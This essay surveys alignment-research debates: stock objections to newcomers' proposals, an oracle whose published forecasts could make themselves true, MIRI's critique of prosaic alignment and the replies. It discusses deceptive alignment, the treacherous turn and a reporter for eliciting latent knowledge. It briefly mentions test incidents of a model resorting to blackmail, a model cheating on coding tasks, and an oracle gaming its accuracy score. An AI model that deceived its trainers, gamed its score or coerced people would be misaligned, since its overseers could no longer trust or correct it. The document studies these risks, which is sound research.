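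Critics repeat the same objections partly because newcomers make similar proposals. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin by suggesting some way to train one AI to help align another. In *Monthly Doom Argument Threads*, LVSN observed that people ask in LessWrong's monthly threads for basic questions why their imagined solution wouldn't work. LVSN wanted to gather and rate the strongest arguments for pessimism on a wiki, because pasting one in would be much easier than explaining the problem to each newcomer.

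LVSN gave this sample argument: an AI can become aligned only by living among humans and evolving as they did, this would take several generations, and there isn't time, so AI will not be aligned. The conclusion follows from the premises, but nothing supports the first premise, and LVSN admitted that the argument might be dumb. People could paste a bad argument like this from a wiki as easily as a good one.

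### Eight objections

A stock objection is an argument that critics can reuse against a whole class of alignment proposals. The eight below are common. Each can show that one version of a proposal fails, but only that another version carries a risk.

1. The system will find the nearest way round a rule. Critics say this to people who propose a list of forbidden or penalised actions. If the designers of a system that maximises happiness forbid it to give people heroin, its next-best plan is probably another drug. Arbital's name for this was the "nearest unblocked strategy". The objection is decisive if the system still has the wrong goal and can search far more widely than the people who wrote the rule. If a model can act only through a few permitted commands, researchers can add the rule, tempt the model to break it and count the evasions.

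2. A measure stops tracking what people want once a system optimises hard for it. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It threatens any plan to maximise a score, such as human approval. It is decisive against unlimited maximisation when the score and the goal are known to come apart, for instance because the system could tamper with the scorer. Otherwise people need to know how much optimisation is too much, and they can plot that. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did so at OpenAI in 2022, with one large model standing in for human judgement. As they optimised language models harder for a cruder imitation of that judgement, the true score rose and then fell.

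3. A model may behave well in training only because misbehaving there would get it corrected. Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" of this kind in 2014, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues called it deceptive alignment in 2019. The argument defeats anyone who claims that a system must be safe because it passed every test of its behaviour. It doesn't show that a particular kind of training produces such a model, or that nobody could detect one. Researchers can train a deceptive model on purpose and see whether a proposed detector catches it.

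4. The method will fail on tasks that people can't judge. This is the usual reply to plans that rely on human feedback, and it motivated much of Paul Christiano's work, including the story of the human simulator. It is decisive when human approval is the only training signal and the task lies beyond human judgement. Short of that, researchers can have non-experts supervise a model on questions whose answers experts know, and measure how much worse the results are.

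5. The system will do what people said and not what they meant. Stories about genies make the same point, and Eliezer Yudkowsky turned it into an argument about AI in 2007. Newcomers hear it when they propose telling an AI in plain English to be good. It is decisive if they haven't said how the sentence would become the system's goal. As a prediction that AI would misread ordinary instructions, it has aged badly. Chris Leong, in *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* (2023), credits OpenAI with almost solving that problem at the first attempt, by training InstructGPT on human feedback. Whether a model that understands an instruction will also act on it is a separate matter, which researchers can test.

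6. The hard part has moved to another place. Philosophers complain in the same way about theories that explain vision by a little man watching a screen inside the head. In alignment, the target is usually a plan for one AI to align another. The plan fails if the helper must already be aligned and at least as capable as the system it checks. But if people can confirm a helper's findings more easily than they could make them, the plan has gained something. Researchers can hide known faults in a model and count how many the helper finds, and how many it invents.

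7. Safe but useless systems will lose to dangerous ones. An AI that does nothing harms nobody, but neither does a rock, and other developers will build something that works. The argument is an ordinary one about competition. It is decisive when a proposal makes a system much less useful and relies on every developer to adopt it voluntarily. In milder cases, people can measure the loss of performance and decide whether anyone would pay it. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that the loss must be large, because many of the steps involved in taking over the world have nothing to do with the task at hand.

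8. The idea will speed up capabilities. Critics raise this about work that makes models easier to understand or steer, since developers can use it to build more powerful ones. It draws on Bostrom's argument of 2002 that people should hurry protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. The objection concerns side effects, so it is seldom a reason to think that a method won't work. It is decisive if the plan starts with building something more dangerous than anyone has yet built. Researchers can measure how far a method raises benchmark scores, though not so easily how much sooner it brings dangerous systems. Leong accepts that human feedback was primarily an advance in capabilities, and he counts it as an advance in alignment as well.

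A proposal that answered all eight objections would still not satisfy everyone. In *Fake alignment solutions*, a reader worried that there might be dozens of convincing fakes for every real solution. One respondent answered that being unable to see how a plan fails is "not a very useful bar to aim for". The respondent wanted a positive case that the plan works, and another that people could recover if they had missed something crucial. Small tests can provide part of the case that a plan works.

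Newcomers can also mistake these replies for a demand for certainty, but Yudkowsky's stated standard is low. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think existing techniques come anywhere near meeting that standard.

### What happens to an oracle

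Suppose a newcomer proposes building an oracle, an AI that answers questions and makes predictions but takes no actions. The author argues that an oracle would be valuable and would have no reason to turn against anyone. (The idea isn't new. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it at length in 2012.)

The first objection is likely to be that the oracle prevents nothing if a rival builds an AI that acts for itself six months later. This objection has held up fairly well, since companies that began with chatbots soon gave them tools and let them carry out tasks. But it counts only against treating the oracle as the final goal. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* treats an oracle as a possible intermediate step that could help with alignment research.

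The newcomer then revises the proposal so that the oracle says which research projects are dangerous and how to persuade the people running them to stop. A critic can reply that this only moves the hard part of the problem, because an oracle that chooses words for their effect on people is acting on the world through its readers.

Even a plain forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose people ask the oracle how likely a bank is to fail and publish the answer. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would both be accurate. If the published risk is 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 98% of the time.

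Now suppose the designers penalise the oracle by the square of the gap between its forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When a published forecast *p* makes itself true, the average penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The penalty is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.0196 for the forecast of 98%, so an oracle that chose its answer to minimise the penalty would forecast 98% and ruin the bank.

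This argument is strong against scoring forecasts that people have already read and acted on, but weak against a model that learned by predicting past events, because its predictions could not have changed those events. Armstrong has already suggested a fix, which is to score the oracle only on forecasts that nobody sees until the outcome is known.

A researcher could use little more than a list of questions to find out whether current models would pick the ruinous forecast. The experiment needs 200 short scenarios about different banks, each explaining how depositors would react. The researcher tells the model that its only task is to earn the best accuracy score.

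- In 100 scenarios, the two forecasts that would come true are 5% and 98%, so the ruinous one earns the smaller penalty.
- In the other 100, they are 2% and 90%. The calm forecast now earns the smaller penalty, 0.0196 against 0.09.
- The model answers each scenario twice, once when its forecast will be published and once when it will stay sealed. Depositors remain calm if the forecast is sealed, so the low number is then correct.

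A model that steers events to improve its score should give high forecasts only in the first 100 scenarios and when they will be published. A model that simply tends to give high forecasts for banks will do so in both sets. If publication raised the share of ruinous forecasts in the first set from 5% to 20%, a test of this size would probably detect it.

If no model steered, the objection would have failed for those models under those instructions. A critic could still argue that a more capable model would steer, or that a model trained on published forecasts would learn to. The second claim could be tested next. If some models did steer, the author would have a reason to seal the forecasts used in training, and could post the test result, which would be better than the original argument.

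### Dismissal as a stage of learning

Wentworth wrote his post to answer people who thought alignment had enough money to fund nearly everyone who wanted to try. They compared it with venture capital, where investors can't pick the winners in advance and so make many different bets. He objected that newcomers' bets resemble one another. Besides plans to have AI align AI, people who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or repeating the process until the problems go away. Those who prefer theory reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, as Wentworth did with his own first bad idea.

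A hypothetical example shows how much it matters that people's ideas are independent. If 100 people each have an independent idea with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.4%. If 75 of them share a single idea, which works for all of them or none, the chance falls to about 74%. If all 100 share four ideas, it is under 19%.

The calculation depends on what counts as the same idea. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the proposals on Wentworth's list weren't crazy or bad at all, and called them "entire research topics unto themselves". Two people who both want to train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans could run quite different experiments, and one could succeed where the other fails. OpenAI had included AI assistance with alignment research in the plan it published in August 2022, a couple of weeks before Wentworth's post. OpenAI's adoption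 of the idea doesn't show that it is sound, but it would be odd to dismiss the idea as a beginner's mistake.

Wentworth estimated, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He thought they could go much faster by looking for holes in their own plans, arguing with people who saw the problem differently and having a second idea ready, so that losing the first hurt less. He had trained about a dozen people at MATS that summer and had the "very tentative and subjective impression" that the programme saved the median participant around three years. He based this on how good their project ideas seemed to him, with no comparison group. He also suggested switching projects as a measure of progress, though people who switch out of discouragement would also score well.

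The commenter moridinamael worried that researchers abandon ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should be asking whether the ideas are guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, the field could end up with many underdeveloped ones. Wentworth answered that critics often give one example of failure to show that a plan breaks under a broad class of surprises, and newcomers reply that this particular surprise is unlikely. For example, sealing an oracle's forecast about a bank solves that one problem, but people will act on many of the oracle's other answers.

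Quintin Pope doubted that people can reason this well without experiments. He thought the community was too quick to dismiss useful ideas, often for the wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making you smile was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but said nobody had yet given him a clear mechanistic reason why it was *bound* to fail. Wentworth replied that in such a young field nobody will prove that an idea fails or that it works. When an idea looks unlikely to succeed, he wrote, the best bet is to drop it, perhaps leaving one or two people to look closer. This directly defends quick dismissal, but the defence works only if those one or two people exist and have the means to carry on.

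Radford Neal, another commenter, worried that when an experienced person tells a newcomer that plan B fails because of Y, the newcomer moves on to plan C and nobody notices if Y is wrong. He thought beginners would find it easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor. Wentworth said he didn't work this way. He gave his trainees little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to defer to him, and he had them practise predicting his objections so that they would keep his views separate from their own. Jan Kulveit was wary of such exercises because he thought it likely that too many people imagining Yudkowsky's objections had, on average, harmed alignment research. Wentworth answered that keeping the views separate had worked pretty well, since trainees sometimes told him that they had predicted his criticism and still disagreed with it.

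Wentworth wants newcomers to find the flaws in their proposals themselves, preferably among equals, and then try again, which is more demanding than a pasted objection.

The votes on this exchange show no clear preference for dismissal or for the other side. Wentworth's post has 168 points, and its two highest-scoring comments are moridinamael's worry, with 84, and Hubinger's defence of the supposedly bad ideas, with 79. Wentworth's answer to moridinamael has 42 points, but his answer to Neal has 40, against 33 for Neal's question.

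### Simple methods that worked

Leong remembered that when he first became interested in alignment, people believed that only a genius could make progress. He thought this belief still led people to overcomplicate things, and he listed recent results from simple methods. In contrast-consistent search, researchers look inside a language model for a direction that corresponds to truth, without relying on the model's output. They train a small probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and are not near 50%. Another team detected lies by asking a model further questions after a suspect answer and feeding the replies into a logistic regression, one of the most basic statistical tools. A third method steers a model by recording its internal activity on a concept and adding that to later runs.

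He thought all of these were still very far from what the field needs, but that a crude baseline helps people decide how ambitious to be and exposes the next obstacle. He considered it a mistake for people to skip a simple idea because they assume somebody would already have noticed if it worked. He acknowledged that the easy discoveries might soon run out, and conceded in a footnote that contrast-consistent search hadn't been as successful as people had hoped.

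One reader of Leong's post *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* liked its mood but asked whether these approaches really scale, whether some of them speed up capabilities and whether they would deal with deceptive alignment. The last two are stock objections, but the reader raised them as questions to settle before anyone invested serious effort. Leong later sought retroactive funding for the post on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. In the discussion there, the researcher Joseph Bloom said he would rather see more results of this kind than more posts promoting them. He didn't think the field was short of ambitious, optimistic people.

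Leong's list has the same weakness as Adam Shimi's historical examples, because it leaves out the simple ideas that failed. Leong also doesn't claim that forum critics had rejected any of these methods, or that the methods began as newcomers' posts. His evidence shows that simple ideas can produce useful tools. Wentworth could accept that, since most of the tools address part of the problem and the newcomers he discussed were proposing to solve all of it.

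Some experienced people tell newcomers to work on a subproblem instead of the whole problem, as in Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*. One reader disagreed, arguing that several plausible lines of research look more like attempts to solve everything at once than like work on a recognised subproblem. The reader also doubted that the page would help a machine learning researcher new to the subject, even one with wrong ideas about it.

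### Newcomers who left, and some who stayed

If stock objections drive people away, we might expect those who leave to mention them. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a programmer in southern Japan explained why he was leaving after four years of trying to become a researcher. Paul Christiano had paid for nine months of his work, and two funds then turned him down. He blamed his results, his weak background in mathematics and machine learning, and his distance from the cities where he could have got to know other researchers. He had jumped between projects and sometimes spent a week on a single job application.

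He wrote that people had treated him well and that only he should have acted differently. He would have liked *more* criticism. He had been full of doubt about whether his research was useful, and wished he had found a patient mentor with time for a weekly call. The people who replied did not dispute his ideas. One agreed that he had tried to produce results too soon, and thought he should have looked for machine learning jobs outside alignment. Another, who had given up on alignment in about 2005 and returned in 2017, urged him to stay in touch.

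In the discussion under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, people responded in much the same way to someone who had stopped trying to become a safety researcher. One commenter thanked him for the attempt and suggested that he train others, do outreach or give feedback on alignment proposals. Another asked whether his obstacles had been technical, such as running out of funding.

In *Research Without Permission*, an outsider to the field reports a more positive experience of criticism. She had worked in product management and relationship coaching, and none of the AI companies or fellowships she applied to accepted her. Her usual readers were always encouraging but rarely helped her think. When she posted in AI communities, strangers challenged her ideas, and she "loved it". She valued their opinion because they had no reason to protect her feelings.

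Other newcomers complain of silence. *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025) describes spending hours on a post and receiving only a couple of downvotes, which also made the post harder for others to find. *Why am I getting downvoted on Lesswrong* makes a similar complaint about a post that pitched a project for improving humanity. This time people answered in detail. They found the pitch vague and compared it to a politician's speech, but one of them liked the linked document's account of the poster's experiments on himself and would have upvoted a post about those. Several also pointed out from his record that only one post had attracted many downvotes, and he agreed that he had come away with a false impression.

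The prospect of criticism can also affect people. Alex Turner, who later objected to builder/breaker, recalls in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that he started out insecure about his credentials, decided to become respected first, and concentrated on "seeming smart and defensible". He stayed in the field, but an author with that aim has an obvious reason to avoid proposals that are easy to attack.

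None of these people says that a stock objection made them abandon an alignment method. They mention money, training, isolation and unexplained downvotes far more often. That counts somewhat against the conduct claim, but the sample is tiny and probably biased, because people who write a public farewell are likely to be on good terms with the community, while those who left angry or embarrassed after one bad thread may never have written about it.

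### How to count the replies

No one seems to have systematically counted how people reply to newcomers' alignment proposals, though someone could do so from the public archives. The sample should include every proposal from a chosen period by an author with, say, fewer than three earlier posts, including proposals with negative scores and those that nobody answered. Researchers who started from famous threads would miss the silence that newcomers complain about. They would also need proposals by established authors for comparison, and a separate category for machine-written proposals.

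Two people, working independently and without seeing names or votes, should then record the following about each reply.

- Which stock objection it uses, if any, and whether it names the step of the proposal that fails.
- Whether the critic claims that the flaw is fatal or only that it is a risk, and whether the argument supports that claim.
- Whether the critic suggests a repair, a test or something specific to read.
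- Whether the tone is hostile, which they should judge separately from whether the objection is correct.

The researchers can afterwards add the votes, the critic's standing and what the author did next, such as answering, revising the proposal, building a prototype or never posting again. With 300 proposals, they could estimate a simple proportion, such as how many received no reply, to within about six percentage points.

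If Wentworth is right, newcomers who receive a specific objection should often return within a year or two with a different and better project. If stock objections stop people from building, newcomers who receive them should drop out more often than those whose equally good proposals draw questions or suggestions for a test. Researchers making that comparison would need experts to rate the proposals without seeing the replies. The comparison could still mislead, because critics may put more effort into answering people who already seem likely to stay.

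## The MIRI critique of prosaic alignment and the replies

Critics have dismissed the plans of established researchers as well as those of newcomers. In the best-documented case, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that most alignment research avoided the hard part of the problem. These critics had helped to found the field, and the researchers they criticised replied at length. The case is unusual because few forum authors can expect such a careful critique or such a large audience for their reply.

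### The case for prosaic alignment

MIRI, originally called the Singularity Institute, worked for years mainly on theory. Its researchers studied, for example, how an ideal agent would make decisions or how it would reason about mathematical statements it couldn't yet prove. They thought people would need to understand minds much better before anyone could align a powerful one.

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should start from existing machine learning. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, for instance by training much larger neural networks. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI of this kind. Christiano considered this route to AGI plausible enough to prepare for, though not certain. If known methods were sufficient, AGI might arrive before anyone could finish a theory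 of minds. Researchers could also study known methods in detail, which they couldn't do with a design that nobody had invented.

The rise of large language models has made his premise look more plausible. MIRI doubted that anyone could align such systems once they were far more capable than people, and the rise of these models hasn't shown that anyone can.

### Capability amplification

Christiano's own plan was iterated amplification. It starts with a weak AI assistant that imitates a careful person working for a short time. A person splits a hard question into parts and gives each part to a copy of the assistant. If the team answers better than the person could alone, it has amplified the person's capability. Researchers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process. Christiano hoped each assistant would be more capable than the last and still be trying to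 help.

Yudkowsky published a critique of this plan in 2018. He could see no single version of it in which everything worked, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse. He doubted that training could produce an exact imitation of a person. A powerful search for a system that behaves like the person might find one that does so to serve some other goal, and nobody knew how to train for the desired behaviour and nothing else. He also doubted that many helpers who each worked briefly and passed on notes could master a difficult subject that none of them understood. Giving each helper more time might ease that problem, but it would make the helpers harder to imitate safely.

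Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the plan, and he published Christiano's replies alongside his objections. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real and largely agreed with the description of them, but he didn't see why they should be as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He thought other approaches, including MIRI's, faced them too, and that researchers who turned to decision theory instead were putting off the key difficulties.

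This exchange is the closest in the dispute to the builder/breaker method as Abram Demski describes it. The critic identified steps that could fail, and the author could say which objections he accepted.

### The discussion of November 2021

Yudkowsky's later criticism was broader. In November 2021 MIRI published a discussion in which he told other researchers that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought most of the work people called alignment was fake, pointless or predictable. He made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, but he expected Olah's work to achieve far too little and come far too late.

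Adam Shimi, who defended flawed ideas the following year in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, was furious. He replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core thought prosaic alignment was impossible. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who sees a car accelerating towards him and decides that nothing can stop it. He said such a conclusion needs a very strong argument, which he didn't think MIRI had given. He thought people believed MIRI's view more readily than its arguments deserved because MIRI had founded the field.

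Shimi also complained that a sweeping dismissal gave researchers nothing to fix, and that they would have benefited from knowing any flaws Yudkowsky saw in their approaches. Another commenter wanted MIRI's core staff to spend an hour a month working on problems within prosaic alignment and publish whatever they found, including the failures.

MIRI's defenders pointed out that Yudkowsky had said people almost certainly wouldn't manage prosaic alignment in time, which is compatible with thinking it very hard but not impossible. One respondent compared him to a doctor worried about ageing whose colleagues keep offering treatments for cancer, which might work but wouldn't stop patients from growing old. The same respondent thought a head count settled little, since most machine learning researchers at the time would have disagreed with Shimi that alignment was a serious problem.

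Rob Bensinger of MIRI then went through some of the research that Shimi had called promising. Yudkowsky had liked one post enough to ask Bensinger to publicise it, and MIRI was helping to pay the person behind another project and employed the person behind a third. So the two sides largely agreed about which work was relatively good, but not about whether any of it would reduce the danger much.

Shimi added notes to his angriest comments, asking people to read them as impressions. He said he had taken Yudkowsky to mean that alignment researchers were producing nothing of value and only pretending to care. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that some of their work was interesting but left them far from a solution. Another participant told Bensinger that MIRI's published work and public remarks had made Shimi's first reading an easy mistake. Newcomers probably misread the criticism too, since even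 an experienced researcher did.

### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, that most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He added that reading the list could not turn anyone into a core alignment researcher, because such a person could have written it without being prompted. In his view, then, the field gave too much credit to people who built easy things.

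Christiano answered later that month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems might well disempower humanity permanently. He also agreed that many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties, because people drift towards whatever research is tractable.

But Christiano thought Yudkowsky moved too easily from "this approach doesn't obviously work" to "this approach is doomed". Only one approach needs to succeed, so a confident pessimist has to show that all of them will fail, including those researchers have yet to invent, perhaps with help from AI. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky's stories relied on an AI far more capable than it would need to be to defeat humanity. The first AI able to defeat humanity would be weaker, and by then people might have aligned systems nearly as capable to help them. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about understanding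 the insides of neural networks. He also thought other researchers hadn't written a list like Yudkowsky's because they didn't consider it a priority.

In the comments, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment said they had privately written many of the same objections before Christiano posted his. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept them private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. The student gave several reasons, in order of importance.

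1. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work.
2. Readers might have dismissed an unknown newcomer's opinions as shallow, and the student had a reputation to protect.
3. Somebody better established would probably write a better reply, as Christiano did.
4. Posting opinions in public was generally frightening.
5. The student was angry about the list and worried that the anger would show.

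Yudkowsky urged people to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. One commenter told him his own writing was the obstacle. The commenter argued that when a respected leader calls everyone else's attempts useless, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. Another said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky didn't answer with contempt, somebody who had learned from him would.

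Someone else answered that people who read these posts for what they imply about status miss their content, and that Yudkowsky's saying everyone's ideas are awful is just another claim to check. This commenter made a habit of ignoring their own thoughts about status, since the aim was to prevent a catastrophe and not to earn Yudkowsky's respect. This is hard to fault as advice to an individual researcher. Another participant objected that people do care about status, whether or not they should, and that people on LessWrong demanded better arguments from those who disagreed with Yudkowsky than from those who agreed. The commenter conceded that the incentives were bad and said the habit was only a way to keep thinking clearly in spite of them.

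One participant defended Yudkowsky's bluntness, saying they would have gone to him first for an opinion on a plan because he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive.

### Two of the plans that Soares reviewed

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit was what he called the sharp left turn. He expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would start working far outside the situations it was trained on, while whatever had kept it aligned would stop working. He usually compares this to human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

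He wrote most of the piece as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. He admitted that he was probably misrepresenting some of them, and he hadn't shown most of them the text because checking it would have delayed him. He also called them all virtuous, and said that nobody who makes a poor attempt at the problem deserves more blame than those who never try.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed developing AI systems that don't lie. Soares's imagined version of Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could then ask a system whether it was planning to deceive them and how to fix it. Soares replied that nobody knows how to make a system that would stay truthful through the sharp left turn. He thought it would be easier to build an AI that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible, since diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. A definition of truthfulness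 has to cover what the listener believes and which phrasings count as manipulation. Nobody could yet reliably aim a very capable AI even at diamond, so he thought the plan assumed the hard part was already solved.

The proposal's author replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve that part. He hoped that institutions for truthful AI would leave society better prepared for problems such as alignment, and that the work would attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise work on anything related. Some of what they learned might prove useful. He couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that if he started on it too early, his work would turn out to have missed the point. He accepted that Soares could blame him for working on something else, but not for failing to notice the problem. He thought it was healthy for Soares to complain, and wanted more people to spend at least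 a little time on the central difficulties.

**Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).** Christiano's group wanted to train a reporter alongside an AI model to reveal what the model knows. Christiano was on holiday, so Soares presented the case for ELK as if another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, were making it. The reporter would reveal when the model began to consider deceiving people, and further training would correct it.

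Soares thought this might fail for two reasons. First, a model's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time. People owe most of their technology to culture rather than to genetic change, and an AI might likewise learn things in ways that its trainers can't easily reverse. Second, the model's concepts might outgrow the reporter. He imagined someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode vision very well, but is baffled when one species takes up abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up, it would be a very capable AI too, and somebody would have to keep it honest.

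Christiano began his long answer by saying that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and try to solve those, even if other difficulties remain and they vaguely sense that more will appear.

He then listed four ways in which a model might gain abilities other than directly through gradient descent.

- It might search internally for good hypotheses or plans.
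- Patterns of activity inside it might compete, so that the ones best at gaining influence spread.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might build new algorithms with alignment problems of their own.

Christiano thought that some of these problems were real but that none was obviously fatal. For example, he argued that a model that is still aligned when it starts looking for better ways to think will try to choose ways that keep it aligned. It might fail, but people who design new AI systems run the same risk. He also rejected the picture of the reporter as a separate mind struggling to decode an alien one, because the plan was to update the reporter after every small step of the model's training. He wanted Soares to describe a particular kind of thinking that the reporter couldn't follow. Without that, he found the sharp left turn "too vague to be helpful".

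John Wentworth, whose research Soares had praised for at least aiming at the hard part, objected that finding a concrete statement of the problem might *be* the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on what they can already describe would never reach it. He compared them to someone who claims to have no idea whether an updated vaccine works until a full clinical trial has finished. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of particular plans that failed because of the difficulty, not a formal statement of it. He thought existing plans failed for simpler reasons first, so he saw no pattern of failures that required the sharp left turn as an explanation.

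Wentworth also thought the method would miss dangers nobody had thought of, and called it the opposite of a security mindset. Christiano replied with a comparison that he admitted was unfair to Wentworth. In it, a cryptographer wants to fix a weakness that allows a known kind of eavesdropping, and a sceptic objects that the real problem is that security is hard. Fixing that weakness won't make the internet secure, but Christiano thought cryptographers make progress by fixing weaknesses like it.

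Christiano's approach is more useful to someone trying to improve a plan, because a researcher who hears only that the reporter will fail after a sharp left turn can't tell which change would help. But a danger can be real before anyone can describe it well, and Wentworth is right that this kind of method would find such a danger late.

Later that year Gabriel Alfour of the startup Conjecture put a similar worry to Christiano, who asked him for similar details. Christiano wanted to know why an AI that makes plans would cope with new situations when the AI supervising it, trained on the same data, would not. His questions eventually turned Alfour's general worry into a mechanism that both could discuss. Alfour said the danger lay in the larger system that a model forms with its tools and notes, which might do harm that no part of the model represents. Christiano agreed that this could happen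 in principle.

### A complaint about too few attempts

Soares counted about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that addressed part of the hard problem. He thought one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations, and two more could make things slightly safer. At least nine seemed to him to assume the problem away or look for a way around it. The count is his own judgement, and it favours the kind of research his institute funded. He explained the overlap by saying that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone he thought was doing such work. People were still arguing in 2026 about who was really working on alignment.

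He still wanted researchers to produce more proposals of a particular kind, and wanted the field to welcome them even when he expected them to fail. He doubted that Wentworth's approach would succeed, but wrote that he would start to like humanity's chances if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such approaches, all fairly independent. Independent attempts are less likely to fail together, which is also why Wentworth worried that newcomers' ideas were so alike.

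One commenter had apparently offered something of that kind. They had designed an agent and proved that, with one setting high enough, it wouldn't try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof relied on strong assumptions, and nobody could run the design in practice. The commenter was astonished that almost no one in the effective altruism community discussed it, and pointed out that it was missing from Soares's review. Like many newcomers, they complained about neglect rather than harsh treatment.

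### The charge of unfalsifiability

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI trained by anything like current methods will develop strange preferences that nobody chose, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

That November, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They argue that the book replaces evidence with parables and that its theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they open by acknowledging that critics expect Mechanize's work to destroy the world.

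Barnett and colleagues object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour tells us little, because companies trained the models to appear friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

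The book's online supplement does offer evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares call alien drives. It lists six kinds of incident, including a model resorting to blackmail in a test, another regularly cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human.

They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly. They think gradient descent is more like how a brain learns. Children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. Like Quintin Pope's objection to the security mindset, this argument replaces an analogy with one the critic thinks is closer to how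 training works.

Finally, they see no reason to expect only one chance to get alignment right. Many stages lie between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft is at one of them, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect people to observe AI systems at such stages and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5 while its models became much more obedient.

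### Answers to the charge

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. argued that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. The absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence of what more capable models will do. S.K. also thought some behaviour really was alien, such as one model's obsession with spirals, and added that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. To show that gradual improvement can fail, S.K. cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI version by version and fails to notice when it goes wrong. Because the scenario is fiction, it shows that the failure is conceivable but not that it is likely.

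Readers raised further objections after someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that people can reason soundly about a future system before there is any data on it. If someone can already describe how a model could deceive its trainers, they have reason to worry that a more capable model will. Another disputed the point about evolution. Gradient descent can alter every parameter, but the people running it typically choose a few simple measures of success and see what works, and DNA could easily encode a rule that simple. Being able to alter every parameter doesn't help much if the training data fit several different goals equally well, as with the human simulator in the ELK report.

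A third reader, who was fairly convinced by the case for pessimism, thought the book had argued it badly and wished critics would answer the best version. In that version, an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. A defender of the essay replied that this was a different argument, and that critics of a book are entitled to respond to the argument it makes. The defender also excused the essay's angry tone as a response to years of contempt from Yudkowsky.

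Barnett had made a similar charge before. Yudkowsky answers such charges by saying that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. This is sometimes true. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict the moves. But people are confident about the chess game because they have seen many others like it, and nobody has seen what happens after the creation of a superintelligence.

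Another respondent to the earlier charge argued that a theory can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. If optimists and pessimists both expect weak AI systems to be mostly friendly, friendly chatbots aren't evidence against either view. This is a good answer to the claim that everyday use has refuted the book, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's level of confidence.

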